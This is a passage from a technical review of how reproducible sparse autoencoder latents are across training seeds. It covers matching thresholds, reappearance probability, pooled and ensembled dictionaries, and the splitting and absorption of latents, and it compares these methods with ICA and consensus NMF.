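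Some researchers report an average similarity instead of a count. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean absolute cosine similarity after Hungarian matching, a measure borrowed from ICA research, and reports 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. This doesn't mean that 80% of the latents recur, because different shares of recurring latents can produce the same average. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all of them would pass a cut-off of 0.7. If 60% of the pairs were identical and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would still be 0.80, but only 60% would pass.

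The absolute value also suits ICA better than SAEs. SAE latents cannot have negative activations, so two latents with opposite directions have opposite effects, but this measure would treat them as identical.

Song and colleagues checked their measure on synthetic data generated from 16 known directions in an 8-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with the correct number of latents, using five seeds. Similarity between runs and similarity to the true directions rose together and ended at comparable values. Similarity to the true directions reached 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for SAEs with a conventional sparsity penalty. Agreement between runs was a good guide to correctness in this test, but the correct number of latents is unknown for a language model.

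### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues give every latent its own score. They choose one SAE as the anchor and compare it with N others that differ only in their random seed. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i in the anchor, and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is that of latent j in run k, the estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7 ]

The term in the sum is 1 if run k contains a latent whose cosine similarity to latent i is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. A latent with a match in 76 of 95 runs has a score of 0.8.

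In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. They compared each latent in the anchor SAE with the other 95 runs, and the mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. They call a latent stable if its reappearance probability is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in at most four). By this definition, 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

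The other 38% must average about 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75. Many of them fall just below the upper cut-off. In an analysis limited to latents with good automatic descriptions, 1,053 scored between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 220 between 0.05 and 0.10.

The mean score is also the average share of the anchor's latents with a match in another run, so 75% is the figure to compare with the 42% for Pythia. The two experiments used different models, layers, widths and matching criteria. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to match. The available results don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

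The type of SAE matters as well. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several types on the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
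| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE had almost no unstable latents but the lowest explained variance. The last two rows suggest that any trade-off between stability and explained variance isn't strict. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, explained as much variance as the TopK SAE with k = 80 and had a third as many unstable latents. More training did not remove the instability of TopK SAEs, whose share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

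All these scores measure only what Himberg and Hyvärinen call algorithmic reliability. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights varied. Lim and colleagues point out that a shared order probably makes the runs easier to match. In the MEG experiment, bootstrapping lowered the reliability scores of most ICA components. The scores of SAE latents might also fall if each run used a different sample of text.

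### Which latents to count

Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs in each setting and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. This test is easier to pass than a score of 0.95 over 95 runs, since a latent that reappears in another run with probability 0.7 would pass about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). On Pythia-70m, 64% of latents were stable by this definition at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128.

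At k = 256, the share was only 3.4%, but 69% of the latents in that dictionary never activated. These dead latents don't affect any reconstruction, yet they count as failures to reproduce. Among the latents that did activate, about 16% were stable. So k = 256 was still less reproducible, but the difference was smaller than it appears from the 3.4% alone.

Rarely active latents raise a similar problem, because a simple count gives every latent the same weight, however rarely it is active. In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%.

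Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, weight each latent by its energy, the average of its squared activation. They treat the comparison as a transport problem in which they move energy from each latent in one SAE to latents in the other, with a larger penalty when the activation patterns differ. The total penalty measures how much the two dictionaries differ, and it splits exactly into a contribution from each latent.

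Suvorikova and colleagues applied this to three small language models, with five seeds and two widths for each. They ranked the latents by energy. The top group, with half the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the cost, while the bottom group, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. Latents that contribute little activation therefore accounted for a disproportionate share of the disagreement between runs. Two runs will usually look more alike when researchers weight latents by energy than when they count them equally.

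### Compared with ICASSO and consensus NMF

Unlike ICASSO's quality index Iq, reappearance probability depends on how many runs a component appears in. In the earlier ICASSO example, a component that appeared in only 5 of 15 runs had an Iq of 0.95. An SAE latent that appeared in 5 of 15 runs would have a match in 4 of the other 14, so its reappearance probability would be 0.29.

Reappearance probability doesn't measure how close the matches are once they pass the cut-off. A latent whose best match in every run has a similarity of 0.75 scores 1, the same as a latent with an exact copy in every run. Iq would separate these cases. Fifteen estimates with a similarity of 0.75 to each other average 0.77 inside the cluster, including the self-pairs, while fifteen exact copies average 1. Unlike reappearance probability, Iq also falls when two components are hard to tell apart.

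The setting ρ in consensus NMF seems closer to reappearance probability, since it is roughly the fraction of runs that must contain a program. But the researcher chooses ρ in advance, whereas reappearance probability is measured for each latent. Consensus NMF also counts a component's neighbours regardless of which runs they come from, so if one run splits a program into two nearly identical components, both count. Reappearance probability counts each run at most once.

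With ρ at 0.3, consensus NMF can keep a program that is absent from most runs, as long as its copies are almost identical. A stable SAE latent needs a match in at least 95% of the other runs, but each match can be quite loose.

### How strict is a cosine of 0.7?

The formula behind consensus NMF's distances, in which the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, puts the cut-offs on the same scale:

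| Cut-off | Distance | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus NMF, simulations | 0.03 | 0.9995 | 1.7° |
| Consensus NMF, loosest original setting | 0.10 | 0.995 | 5.7° |
| Consensus NMF, later study of gut cells | 0.30 | 0.955 | 17° |
| Usual cut-off for SAEs | 0.77 | 0.70 | 46° |

Most SAE latents would probably fail the original consensus NMF cut-offs. In the Pythia experiment, even the pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of only 0.72.

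The comparison is inexact because consensus NMF applies τ to an average distance over many neighbours, while SAE researchers apply a cosine threshold of 0.7 to the single best match in each run. Gene programs, like mutational signatures, also have no negative weights, so unrelated programs are more similar than unrelated SAE directions, which can have negative entries. The same cosine is therefore stronger evidence of a match between SAE directions.

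In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's activations, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036, so a cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from zero. The closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. A match at 0.7 is therefore practically impossible by chance if the directions are spread evenly through the space.

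Real dictionaries are not spread evenly, so a control with realistic geometry is more convincing. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary in its 512-dimensional space, which kept all the angles within it but removed any relation to the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent had a match at 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of cut-offs. The many stable latents in the ordinary GPT-2 experiment therefore depend on structure the language model learned, not on SAE training alone.

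A cosine of 0.7 is still far from showing that two directions are the same. If d and e have length one and a cosine of 0.7, then

e = 0.7d + 0.71u

where u is a direction perpendicular to d. The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so only 49% of the squared length of e lies along d, and 51% lies in a direction that d doesn't contain at all.

The choice of matching method matters for merged components, which consensus NMF tries to filter out. Suppose an SAE latent from one run is an equal mix of two perpendicular latents from the anchor. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Nearest-neighbour matching with a cut-off of 0.7 would match it to both, even though that run found neither separately. The Hungarian algorithm would match it to only one.

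A latent's matches also need not resemble each other. Suppose a latent has a match with cosine similarity 0.7 in each of two other runs, and the parts of those matches perpendicular to the latent are orthogonal to each other. The cosine similarity between the two matches is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is too low for them to count as matches of each other. A latent could therefore in principle have a reappearance probability of 1 even though its matches do not form a tight group.

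Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher cut-off lowers the stable share and raises the unstable share for every type of SAE, but doesn't change the order of the types. Comparisons between SAE types are therefore more robust than the percentages, and the figures of 52% and 10% apply only at a cut-off of 0.7.

### The same direction with different activations

Even two identical decoder directions can belong to latents with different roles. A latent adds its direction only when it is active, and the decoder doesn't determine when that is. Suvorikova and colleagues measure activation similarity as

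E[hᵢhⱼ] / √(E[hᵢ²] E[hⱼ²])

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of the two latents and E is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can differ completely, even if the reconstruction is perfect. For example, suppose every activation vector is zg, where g is a fixed direction and z is a positive number that varies between inputs. One latent is active when z is at most 2, and another when z is above 2. Each adds zg when active, so both have the decoder direction g and their decoder similarity is 1. But they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.

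For the opposite case, let every activation vector be z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent adds zg₁ and the other adds zg₂. They always activate together and with equal strength, so their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

These constructions show what is possible, but not how often it happens in trained SAEs. To check this, Lim and colleagues correlated each stable latent's activations with those of its best match in another run, using 1.31 million tokens held out from training. The median correlation was 0.90 at k = 64 and k = 128. It was at most 0.03 with the second-best match, and also with the nearest neighbour in the latent's own dictionary. So the matched latents were usually active on the same tokens, and the decoder comparison had not simply picked any latent with a similar direction.

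The median correlation was 0.90, so half were lower. The test used one small model and covered only latents that had a match in both other runs, so it doesn't show whether latents that narrowly fail the decoder cut-off have counterparts with similar activations.

Matching latents by activations can also lead to the same overall conclusions as matching them by decoder directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tried both on CLIP, a model that links images and text. To match by activations, it recorded each latent's mean activation on each of 50,000 images and paired latents whose activations were similar across the images. The training methods ranked in the same order under both pairings on all three measures of consistency. This supports ranking methods with the decoder comparison, which takes less compute, though the two pairings could still disagree about individual latents.

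A stricter test checks whether removing a latent and removing its match change the model's output in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) applied this test to two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, pairing latents by their decoder directions with the Hungarian algorithm. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed.

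Li also looked at pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, which is close to the definition of a shared latent. Every pair that passed was in this group, but 41% of the group's pairs failed in one setting, 21% in another and 11% in the third. In these image models, similarities above 0.7 were therefore necessary but not sufficient for two latents to have the same effect.

As a check, Li copied each SAE and reassigned the encoder vectors among the copy's latents without changing the decoder. Each latent in the copy had a decoder similarity of 1 to its original but responded to different inputs. None of the 640 pairs passed.

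The decoder and activation similarities can be combined to show how close a pair has to be. Let c be the decoder similarity, a the activation similarity, and r the strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first. At the layer where the SAE operates, the squared difference between what the two latents add, divided by the squared size of what the first adds, is

1 + r² − 2rca

The error is smallest when r = ca, where it equals 1 − (ca)². For a pair with c = 0.7 and perfectly matching activation patterns (a = 1), the smallest possible error is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that Li allows. To pass, a pair needs a ca of at least 0.87. Li used this error to predict which pairs would pass the output test, and was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

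## Can latents from many runs be pooled into one better dictionary?

Reappearance probability identifies the latents that most runs find, but every SAE also contains latents that few other runs share. Gerasimov and colleagues used this score to build new SAEs from the latents of many runs. Their procedure is the closest published SAE counterpart to consensus NMF. It produced more stable dictionaries with little loss in reconstruction quality, but it lacks some of consensus NMF's safeguards.

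### Building the pooled SAE

The procedure starts with a set of SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents. It goes through their decoder directions one at a time, first all those of run 1, then all those of run 2, and so on. A direction e enters the pool only if

cos(e, f) < 0.7 for every direction f already in the pool

A latent that recurs in every run should therefore enter the pool only once. Gerasimov and colleagues then estimated how likely each pooled latent was to reappear in the source runs, and used the 16,384 most likely to reappear to initialize a new SAE. For comparison, they built a second SAE from the 16,384 least likely to reappear and a third from a uniform random sample of the pool.

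The selected latents come from different runs, so they have never reconstructed an activation together. Gerasimov and colleagues tuned each new SAE on about 2 million tokens, or 0.2% of the text they used to train each source SAE.

### Reconstruction and benchmark scores

After tuning, the SAE with the most probable latents explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The SAE with the least probable latents did worse than one that started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens.

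The uniform sample performed almost as well as the most probable latents. It contains many latents that rarely recur, because every run adds its own to the pool. Recurrence therefore seems to matter less for reconstruction than the poor result of the least probable latents suggests. The main benefit of choosing the most probable latents is stability.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to make latents more stable by changing the training loss to give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. This reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance, whereas pooling reduced the share without that drop in explained variance. They note that they showed this for pools from several runs, and not that a single run could do the same.

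They then compared the pooled SAE with an ordinary one on four tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Sparse probing measures how well the best single latent identifies a category. In automatic interpretation, a language model describes what a latent responds to, then uses the description to predict which passages activate it. Stable latents in the ordinary SAE already scored higher on automatic interpretation than unstable ones, so selecting them should raise the average score.

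SCR starts with a biased classifier. It might learn to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Removing the latents most closely linked to gender should make it more accurate on balanced data. The score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

If the biased classifier had an accuracy of 60% and the balanced one 90%, the ordinary SAE's score would mean that accuracy improved to 68.1%, and the pooled SAE's score that it improved to 67.7%. TPP also removes latents and checks whether this affects the intended category more than others. The TPP score dropped by 16%, the largest relative change of the four.

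Two scores rose slightly and two fell slightly, and the comparison has no error bars. So the pooled SAE is about as useful as an ordinary one on these tests, but there is no good evidence that it is better.

### How the steps differ from consensus NMF

| Step | Consensus NMF | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Group similar components | K-means | Cosine of 0.7 or more with a latent already in the pool |
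| Represent each group | Median of its members | First member processed |
| Remove rare components | Before grouping, with a distance threshold | After grouping, by keeping the 16,384 most probable |
| Final fit | Usages only, with the programs fixed | Further training that can change the decoder directions |

Taking the first member of a group ignores information from the others. Three directions with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to each other each have a similarity of 0.91 to their average, so the average represents the group better than any member. But an average direction would need a new encoder vector, while each pooled latent already has one that worked in its own SAE. ICASSO's centrotype keeps this advantage because it is an actual member of the group, chosen for being the most central.

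Because the dictionary size is fixed, the procedure always selects 16,384 latents, regardless of how many recur reliably. In one example from Gerasimov and colleagues, the selection included latents with a reappearance probability of only about 0.3.

Selection can also make latents look more stable than they are, because the stability scores come from the same runs that supplied the latents. With four source runs, a latent can be matched in at most three other runs. A latent that has a 0.5 probability of reappearing in any given run has a one-in-eight chance of matching in all three, and would then look perfectly stable. Comparing the selected latents with new runs would reveal this overestimate.

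The final fit is the most important difference, because it can undo the selection. Tuning the pooled SAE moved some latents towards lower reappearance probabilities, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction. That makes sense, since the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and has no term for recurrence. Longer tuning might therefore undo more of the selection.

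Freezing the selected latents, as MUSE-XAE does with its signatures, would prevent this drift. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a similar approach, selecting a core of latents after each training run and freezing their encoder directions during the next. It selects them by how much they contribute to the language model's next-token predictions, so a latent doesn't have to recur in independent runs to enter the core.

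Marvi and colleagues followed the consensus NMF procedure more closely in their study of brain responses and vision networks. They kept its filtering, clustering and medians, but replaced the final fit. For each consensus component, they found the most correlated component in every run and averaged the weights of these matches. As in RAICAR, a run that missed a component still contributes its closest match to the average. Their study shows that the procedure works on neural network activations, but they used it with NMF and only 20 components per run.

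### The order of processing changes the pool

The first latent to enter the pool keeps similar ones out, so the result depends on which run comes first. Consider three directions in a plane:

A = (1, 0), B = (0.71, 0.71), C = (0, 1)

A and C are perpendicular. B lies halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the cut-off. If the order is A, B, C, the pool ends up with A and C, because B is too close to A. If the order is B, A, C, the pool ends up with only B, because A and C are both too close to it.

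Suppose nine of ten runs find A and C as separate latents, and one run merges them into B. If the run with the merge comes first, B enters the pool and keeps out every copy of A and C. B then gets a reappearance probability of 1, because each of the other runs contains a latent with a similarity of 0.71 to it. The distance filter in consensus NMF would discard B whatever the order of the runs.

A cut-off of 0.9 would solve this case. All three directions would enter the pool, but B would have no matches, while A and C would each have a match in eight of the other nine runs. However, a latent whose copies have a similarity of only 0.8 to each other would enter the pool ten times, each time with a score of 0.

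B is an extreme case because it is an equal mix. An uneven mix such as 0.8A + 0.6C would keep out A but not C. It is unclear how often merges displace real latents in practice, but some latents do resemble several others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some had high decoder similarity to more than one latent in the smaller SAE. Such latents may be less common in Gerasimov and colleagues' pool, where all the source SAEs have the same width. The insertion experiment also supports removing near-duplicates, since adding latents similar to existing ones made reconstruction worse.

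Processing order also affects which run supplies most of the dictionary. A latent that recurs in 95% of runs has about a 95% chance of being in run 1, and if it is there, the dictionary will usually use run 1's version. The most probable latents are therefore likely to come mostly from run 1, with latents from later runs replacing run 1's less reproducible ones.

A good test of the whole procedure would be to build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare the results. Tuning two SAEs from the same pool would not be a fair test, because a shared starting point can itself make them agree. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found this effect in archetypal SAEs, which restrict decoder directions to combinations of reference points from the data and had seemed unusually stable. Their stability came from their fixed starting directions rather than the restriction, since an ordinary TopK SAE with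 the same starting directions and no restriction was even more stable. On Pythia-160M, disagreement between runs was 0.200 for random starts, 0.170 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.112 for ordinary SAEs with the fixed start.

### Keeping every latent

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the problem of choosing representatives by keeping all the latents. They average the reconstructions of J SAEs trained with different seeds, and prove that this is equivalent to one SAE with all their dictionaries side by side:

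x̂ = D₁(z₁/J) + D₂(z₂/J) + … + D_J(z_J/J) + b

Here Dⱼ and zⱼ are the dictionary and latent activations of run j, and b is the average offset. Each latent keeps its direction but contributes 1/J as much as before. If all eight runs find the same latent, the combined dictionary contains it eight times.

Gadgil and colleagues compared combinations of eight SAEs with a single SAE that had the same total number of latents. The combination explained more of the variance on Gemma 2-2B (97.4% against 94.8%) but less on Pythia-160M (92.9% against 98.7%). It was much more stable on both models. They measured stability by taking each latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the other repetitions and averaging over all latents. On Gemma, this score was 0.63 for the combination and 0.27 for the single SAE.

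The combination also scored higher for stability than an ordinary SAE from a single run, but part of this comes from how stability is measured. Combining SAEs gives each latent more chances of a match without making any individual latent more reproducible. With five repetitions, a latent from an ordinary SAE can have a match in any of four other SAEs. A latent from a combination of eight can have one in any of the 32 SAEs that make up the other four combinations. If each SAE has a 20% chance of containing a match, the chance of at least one match rises from 59% to 99.9%.

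Duplicates can also make the combined dictionary harder to use. Gadgil and colleagues ran the SCR test on the classifier for professors and nurses, removing the 20 latents most closely linked to gender. The combination scored 0.021, while the wide SAE scored 0.047. They suggest that the combination has more than 20 similar latents for gender. For example, if each of the eight SAEs had five gender latents, removing 20 would leave half. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled SAE should have less of this problem because they remove near-duplicates.

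Gadgil and colleagues also tried boosting, in which each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. The combined SAEs explained 99.5% of the variance on Gemma and scored 0.066 on the same SCR test. But each SAE learns from different data, so boosting provides no evidence about which latents recur.

### Training runs that agree

If independent runs agreed well enough, researchers would not need to pool them. *Beyond SAEs* proposes a method called ConSDL that removes the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes its latent activations in a single step, and they can be some way from the best ones for the current dictionary. ConSDL instead searches for the best activations a for each input x by solving

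minimise ½‖x − Da − b‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ subject to aⱼ ≥ 0

The second term encourages sparsity, but it also makes the activations too small, so ConSDL refits the nonzero ones without that term. It then updates the dictionary D and repeats. An extra penalty applies when two very similar directions are active on the same input.

Across 36 settings on two image models and two small language models, matched directions from different ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best competing type. Agreement between activations was 13.3% higher than the best competitor's. ConSDL takes more compute to train than an ordinary SAE, and *Beyond SAEs* did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

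*Beyond SAEs* also shows that duplicates can inflate agreement between runs. A dictionary that repeats its easiest directions will look consistent even if it represents fewer concepts. On the image model CLIP, ConSDL without the penalty for similar directions had a higher average similarity between runs (0.85) than the full method (0.78), but 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were duplicates, compared with one in the full method.

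A simpler approach is to penalise squared weights during training. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tried this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents whose encoder and decoder both matched across three seeds rose from less than 2% to about 35%.

However, most of the latents died, with the number of live latents falling from 16,384 to 1,699 at k = 40. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their penalised SAEs with ordinary SAEs of that size. Their unpenalised SAEs were also unusually inconsistent. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found matches in both other runs for 64% of latents on the same language model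 at k = 64.

The surviving latents were somewhat better for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to change the text the model produces. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But these trials included only latents with a valid automatic explanation, and with the penalty only 185 of the 300 sampled latents had one.

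*Aligned Training* (2026) keeps the full dictionary and instead requires the dot product of each latent's encoder vector and decoder direction to be 1. This constraint improved agreement between seeds for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

ConSDL, weight penalties and aligned training all leave the runs independent, so agreement between them is still evidence that the data favour particular latents. By contrast, *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar latents, so two SAEs could both learn a latent that neither would have learned alone. The paper also uses synthetic data, which are more informative than this agreement because researchers can compare the latents with known features.

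*SharedSAE* (2026) jointly trains one dictionary of 32,768 latents for four different language models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. It calls a latent "consensus" if each model uses it on at least 0.1% of tokens. There were 10,776 consensus latents, while 19,190 fell below the cut-off in every model. When the sample grew from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, 92% of consensus latents kept their classification, compared with only 22% of the latents specific to one model. Because these results describe a single dictionary, they don't show whether another seed would produce the same latents.

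## What breaks when components overlap, split or share a subspace?

Consensus methods assume that each true component appears about once in every run. Himberg and Hyvärinen state that if a component is reliable, almost every run should produce an estimate very close to the ideal one. With K components per run, the pooled estimates should then form K compact clusters. stabilized-ica sorts the pooled estimates into K clusters, and consensus NMF does the same with k-means.

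ICA nearly meets this assumption because FastICA keeps the sources within a run uncorrelated, so no run can return the same source twice. SAE training does not impose this constraint, and the directions of an overcomplete dictionary must overlap, so one run may use three latents where another uses one.

The GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests how far the number of clusters can be from K. About 10% of the anchor's 16,384 latents were unstable, with matches in at most four of the other 95 runs. If the other runs are similar, all 96 together contain about 154,000 unstable latents. With at most five latents per group, these would form at least 31,000 groups, nearly twice K, not counting the stable latents. K-means with K clusters would have to combine unrelated latents. The density filter in consensus NMF would remove most of the unstable latents first, but then K would be too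 high, because only about half the latents in each run are stable.

### Two matches can join perpendicular directions

Matching latents by cosine is not transitive. At the usual cut-off for SAEs, a cosine of 0.7 or an angle of 45.6°, latent a can match b and b can match c even when a and c are perpendicular. If b has a cosine of exactly 0.7 with both, the angle between a and c can be anything from 0° to 91.1°, so their cosine can be as low as −0.02. This matters much less at the strictest cut-off Kotliar and colleagues used for gene programs, an angle of 1.7°, because a chain would need at least 53 matches to reach a perpendicular direction, compared with two at 0.7.

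One latent in *Beyond SAEs* had cosines of 0.65 and 0.79 with its matches in two other runs. Only the second match passes the 0.7 cut-off, yet the texts that activated the latent most strongly showed the same pattern in all three runs. Given these two values, the cosine between the matches themselves could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.98.

The effect on a consensus depends on how it groups latents. In the earlier example, nine of ten runs find two perpendicular latents, A and C, and the tenth merges them into B, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Single linkage joins two clusters if their closest members match, so B connects all 19 latents into one cluster. The average of that cluster points exactly along B, so the consensus component is the merged latent that only one run found.

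Average linkage does better here. It puts the nine copies of A in one cluster and the nine copies of C in another, then adds B to one of them, say A's. The mean similarity between the two clusters is now 9 × 0.71 / 90, or 0.07, so they stay apart, and B shifts the average of A's cluster only slightly towards C. Average linkage has more trouble with latents that lie evenly along an arc, because no gap divides them. At a cut-off of 0.7, it would join two neighbouring stretches of equal width if each spans less than about 43°. Small differences between runs would then decide where each cluster begins. Greedy grouping, which Gerasimov and colleagues used for their pool, has another problem, because its result also depends on the order of the runs.

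A stricter rule can prevent chains by requiring every member of a group to have a cosine of at least 0.93 with a common centre. No two members can then be more than 43.2° apart, so every pair also has a cosine of at least 0.7. However, this rule would exclude latents like the one in *Beyond SAEs*.

Conflicts seem uncommon between any two runs, since nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result. But single linkage merges A and C if even one latent in the whole pool matches both. If each run has a 1% chance of containing such a latent, the chance that at least one of 96 runs contains one is 62%.

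### One latent in one run, several in another

A run can also split a latent that another run keeps whole. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a latent for punctuation marks splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. The parts can be harder to recognise than these. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes at least ten latents in GPT-2 small that split a single binary attribute about position in a sentence between them. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and these sets hardly overlapped.

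Absorption is a less visible kind of division. Suppose one run has a latent for country names and another for France, and both are active on the word "France". In a second run, the France latent can also add the country direction, so the country latent is inactive on that word. This uses one fewer active latent but leaves an unexplained gap in the country latent's activity. The review reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rise with dictionary width and sparsity. It also gives a proof, for one idealised family of SAEs, that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. The proof doesn't establish that the best possible solution has absorption.

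Most research on splitting compares dictionaries of different widths, whereas a consensus usually pools runs of the same width. Peng and colleagues predict that a general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should return in a still larger one, next to its more specific versions. They found instances of this in their embedding models, where recovery of a general category fell and then rose as width increased. In the middle of such a transition, some same-width runs might produce the general latent and others only the specific ones.

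Suppose six of ten runs have one punctuation latent and the other four split it into three, with clearly different directions. RAICAR, which takes exactly one estimate from each run, would put one of the three parts, probably commas, into the punctuation group. The other two parts would form groups filled out with substitutes from the six runs that didn't split. Consensus NMF with ρ at 0.3 requires three close neighbours in a pool of ten runs. Each comma latent has three, one in each of the other runs that split, so it passes. Consensus NMF therefore keeps the punctuation latent and all three parts, giving four latents where every run had either one or three. On a comma, the punctuation latent and the comma latent overlap in what they explain.

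### Optimal transport between dictionaries

One way to handle one-to-many matches is to let a latent have several partners, each with a share. Suvorikova and colleagues do this when they move energy between dictionaries, using a method called optimal transport. They first scale the energies so that each dictionary's total is 1. A plan is a table in which the entry Pⱼₖ is the amount that goes from latent j in one SAE to latent k in the other. Each row has to add up to the energy of j, and each column to the energy of k. The cost of moving one unit of energy is

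cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ)

where ρⱼₖ is the activation similarity of the two latents. Suvorikova and colleagues choose the plan with the lowest total cost, plus a small penalty that spreads energy over more pairs and makes the plan easier to compute.

In their model of a split, one SAE has a latent with activation z, and the other divides the same inputs among several latents that share its decoder direction. If a part has energy m₁ out of a total of m, its activation similarity to the whole latent is m₁/√(m · m₁) = √(m₁/m). For example, a punctuation latent might split in the proportions 60, 30 and 10:

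| Latent in the other run | Share of the energy | Activation similarity | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 60% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Periods | 30% | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Question marks | 10% | 0.32 | 1.37 |

Matching latents by activation similarity with a cut-off of 0.7 would find only the comma latent, and the other two would look like new discoveries. The transport plan shows that the punctuation latent has split, because it assigns 60%, 30% and 10% of that latent's energy to the three parts and all of each part's energy back to it. The total transport cost is still 0.68 out of a possible 2, although the two dictionaries reconstruct every input identically, so a high cost doesn't mean that the runs found different things.

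For absorption, suppose the country and France latents have energies of 10 and 2, perpendicular directions, and equal strength on the word "France". After absorption, their energies are 8 and 4. As the entropy penalty shrinks to zero, the plan sends all of the old France latent's energy to the new France latent. It sends 80% of the old country latent's energy to the new country latent and the other 20%, exactly the share that the country latent lost, to the new France latent.

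Comparing decoder directions would miss this. The two country latents have a decoder similarity of 1, even though one of them does not fire on France. The new France latent is an equal mix of two perpendicular directions, so its cosine is 0.71 with both the old France latent and the country latent. It lies between them as B did in the earlier example, so absorption in a single run can create the kind of bridge that makes single linkage merge distinct components.

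Overlap between real latents can be just as lopsided. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 latents on a very small language model, TinyStories-1M, and compared two latents from different seeds that both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On documents about family, 98.75% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but that energy made up only 54.76% of the second latent's total, a difference that a yes-or-no match would hide. They add that these fractions don't show that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output.

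The plan has limitations as a basis for a consensus. It must assign all the energy, so a latent with no counterpart still gets partners, much like the substitutes in RAICAR, and only the high cost distinguishes them from real counterparts. It compares two dictionaries at a time, and the largest in these experiments had 6,144 latents. It also depends on the text. In TinyStories-1M, the way the same latents shared their energy differed significantly between documents about family and documents about animals in 91 of 120 tests.

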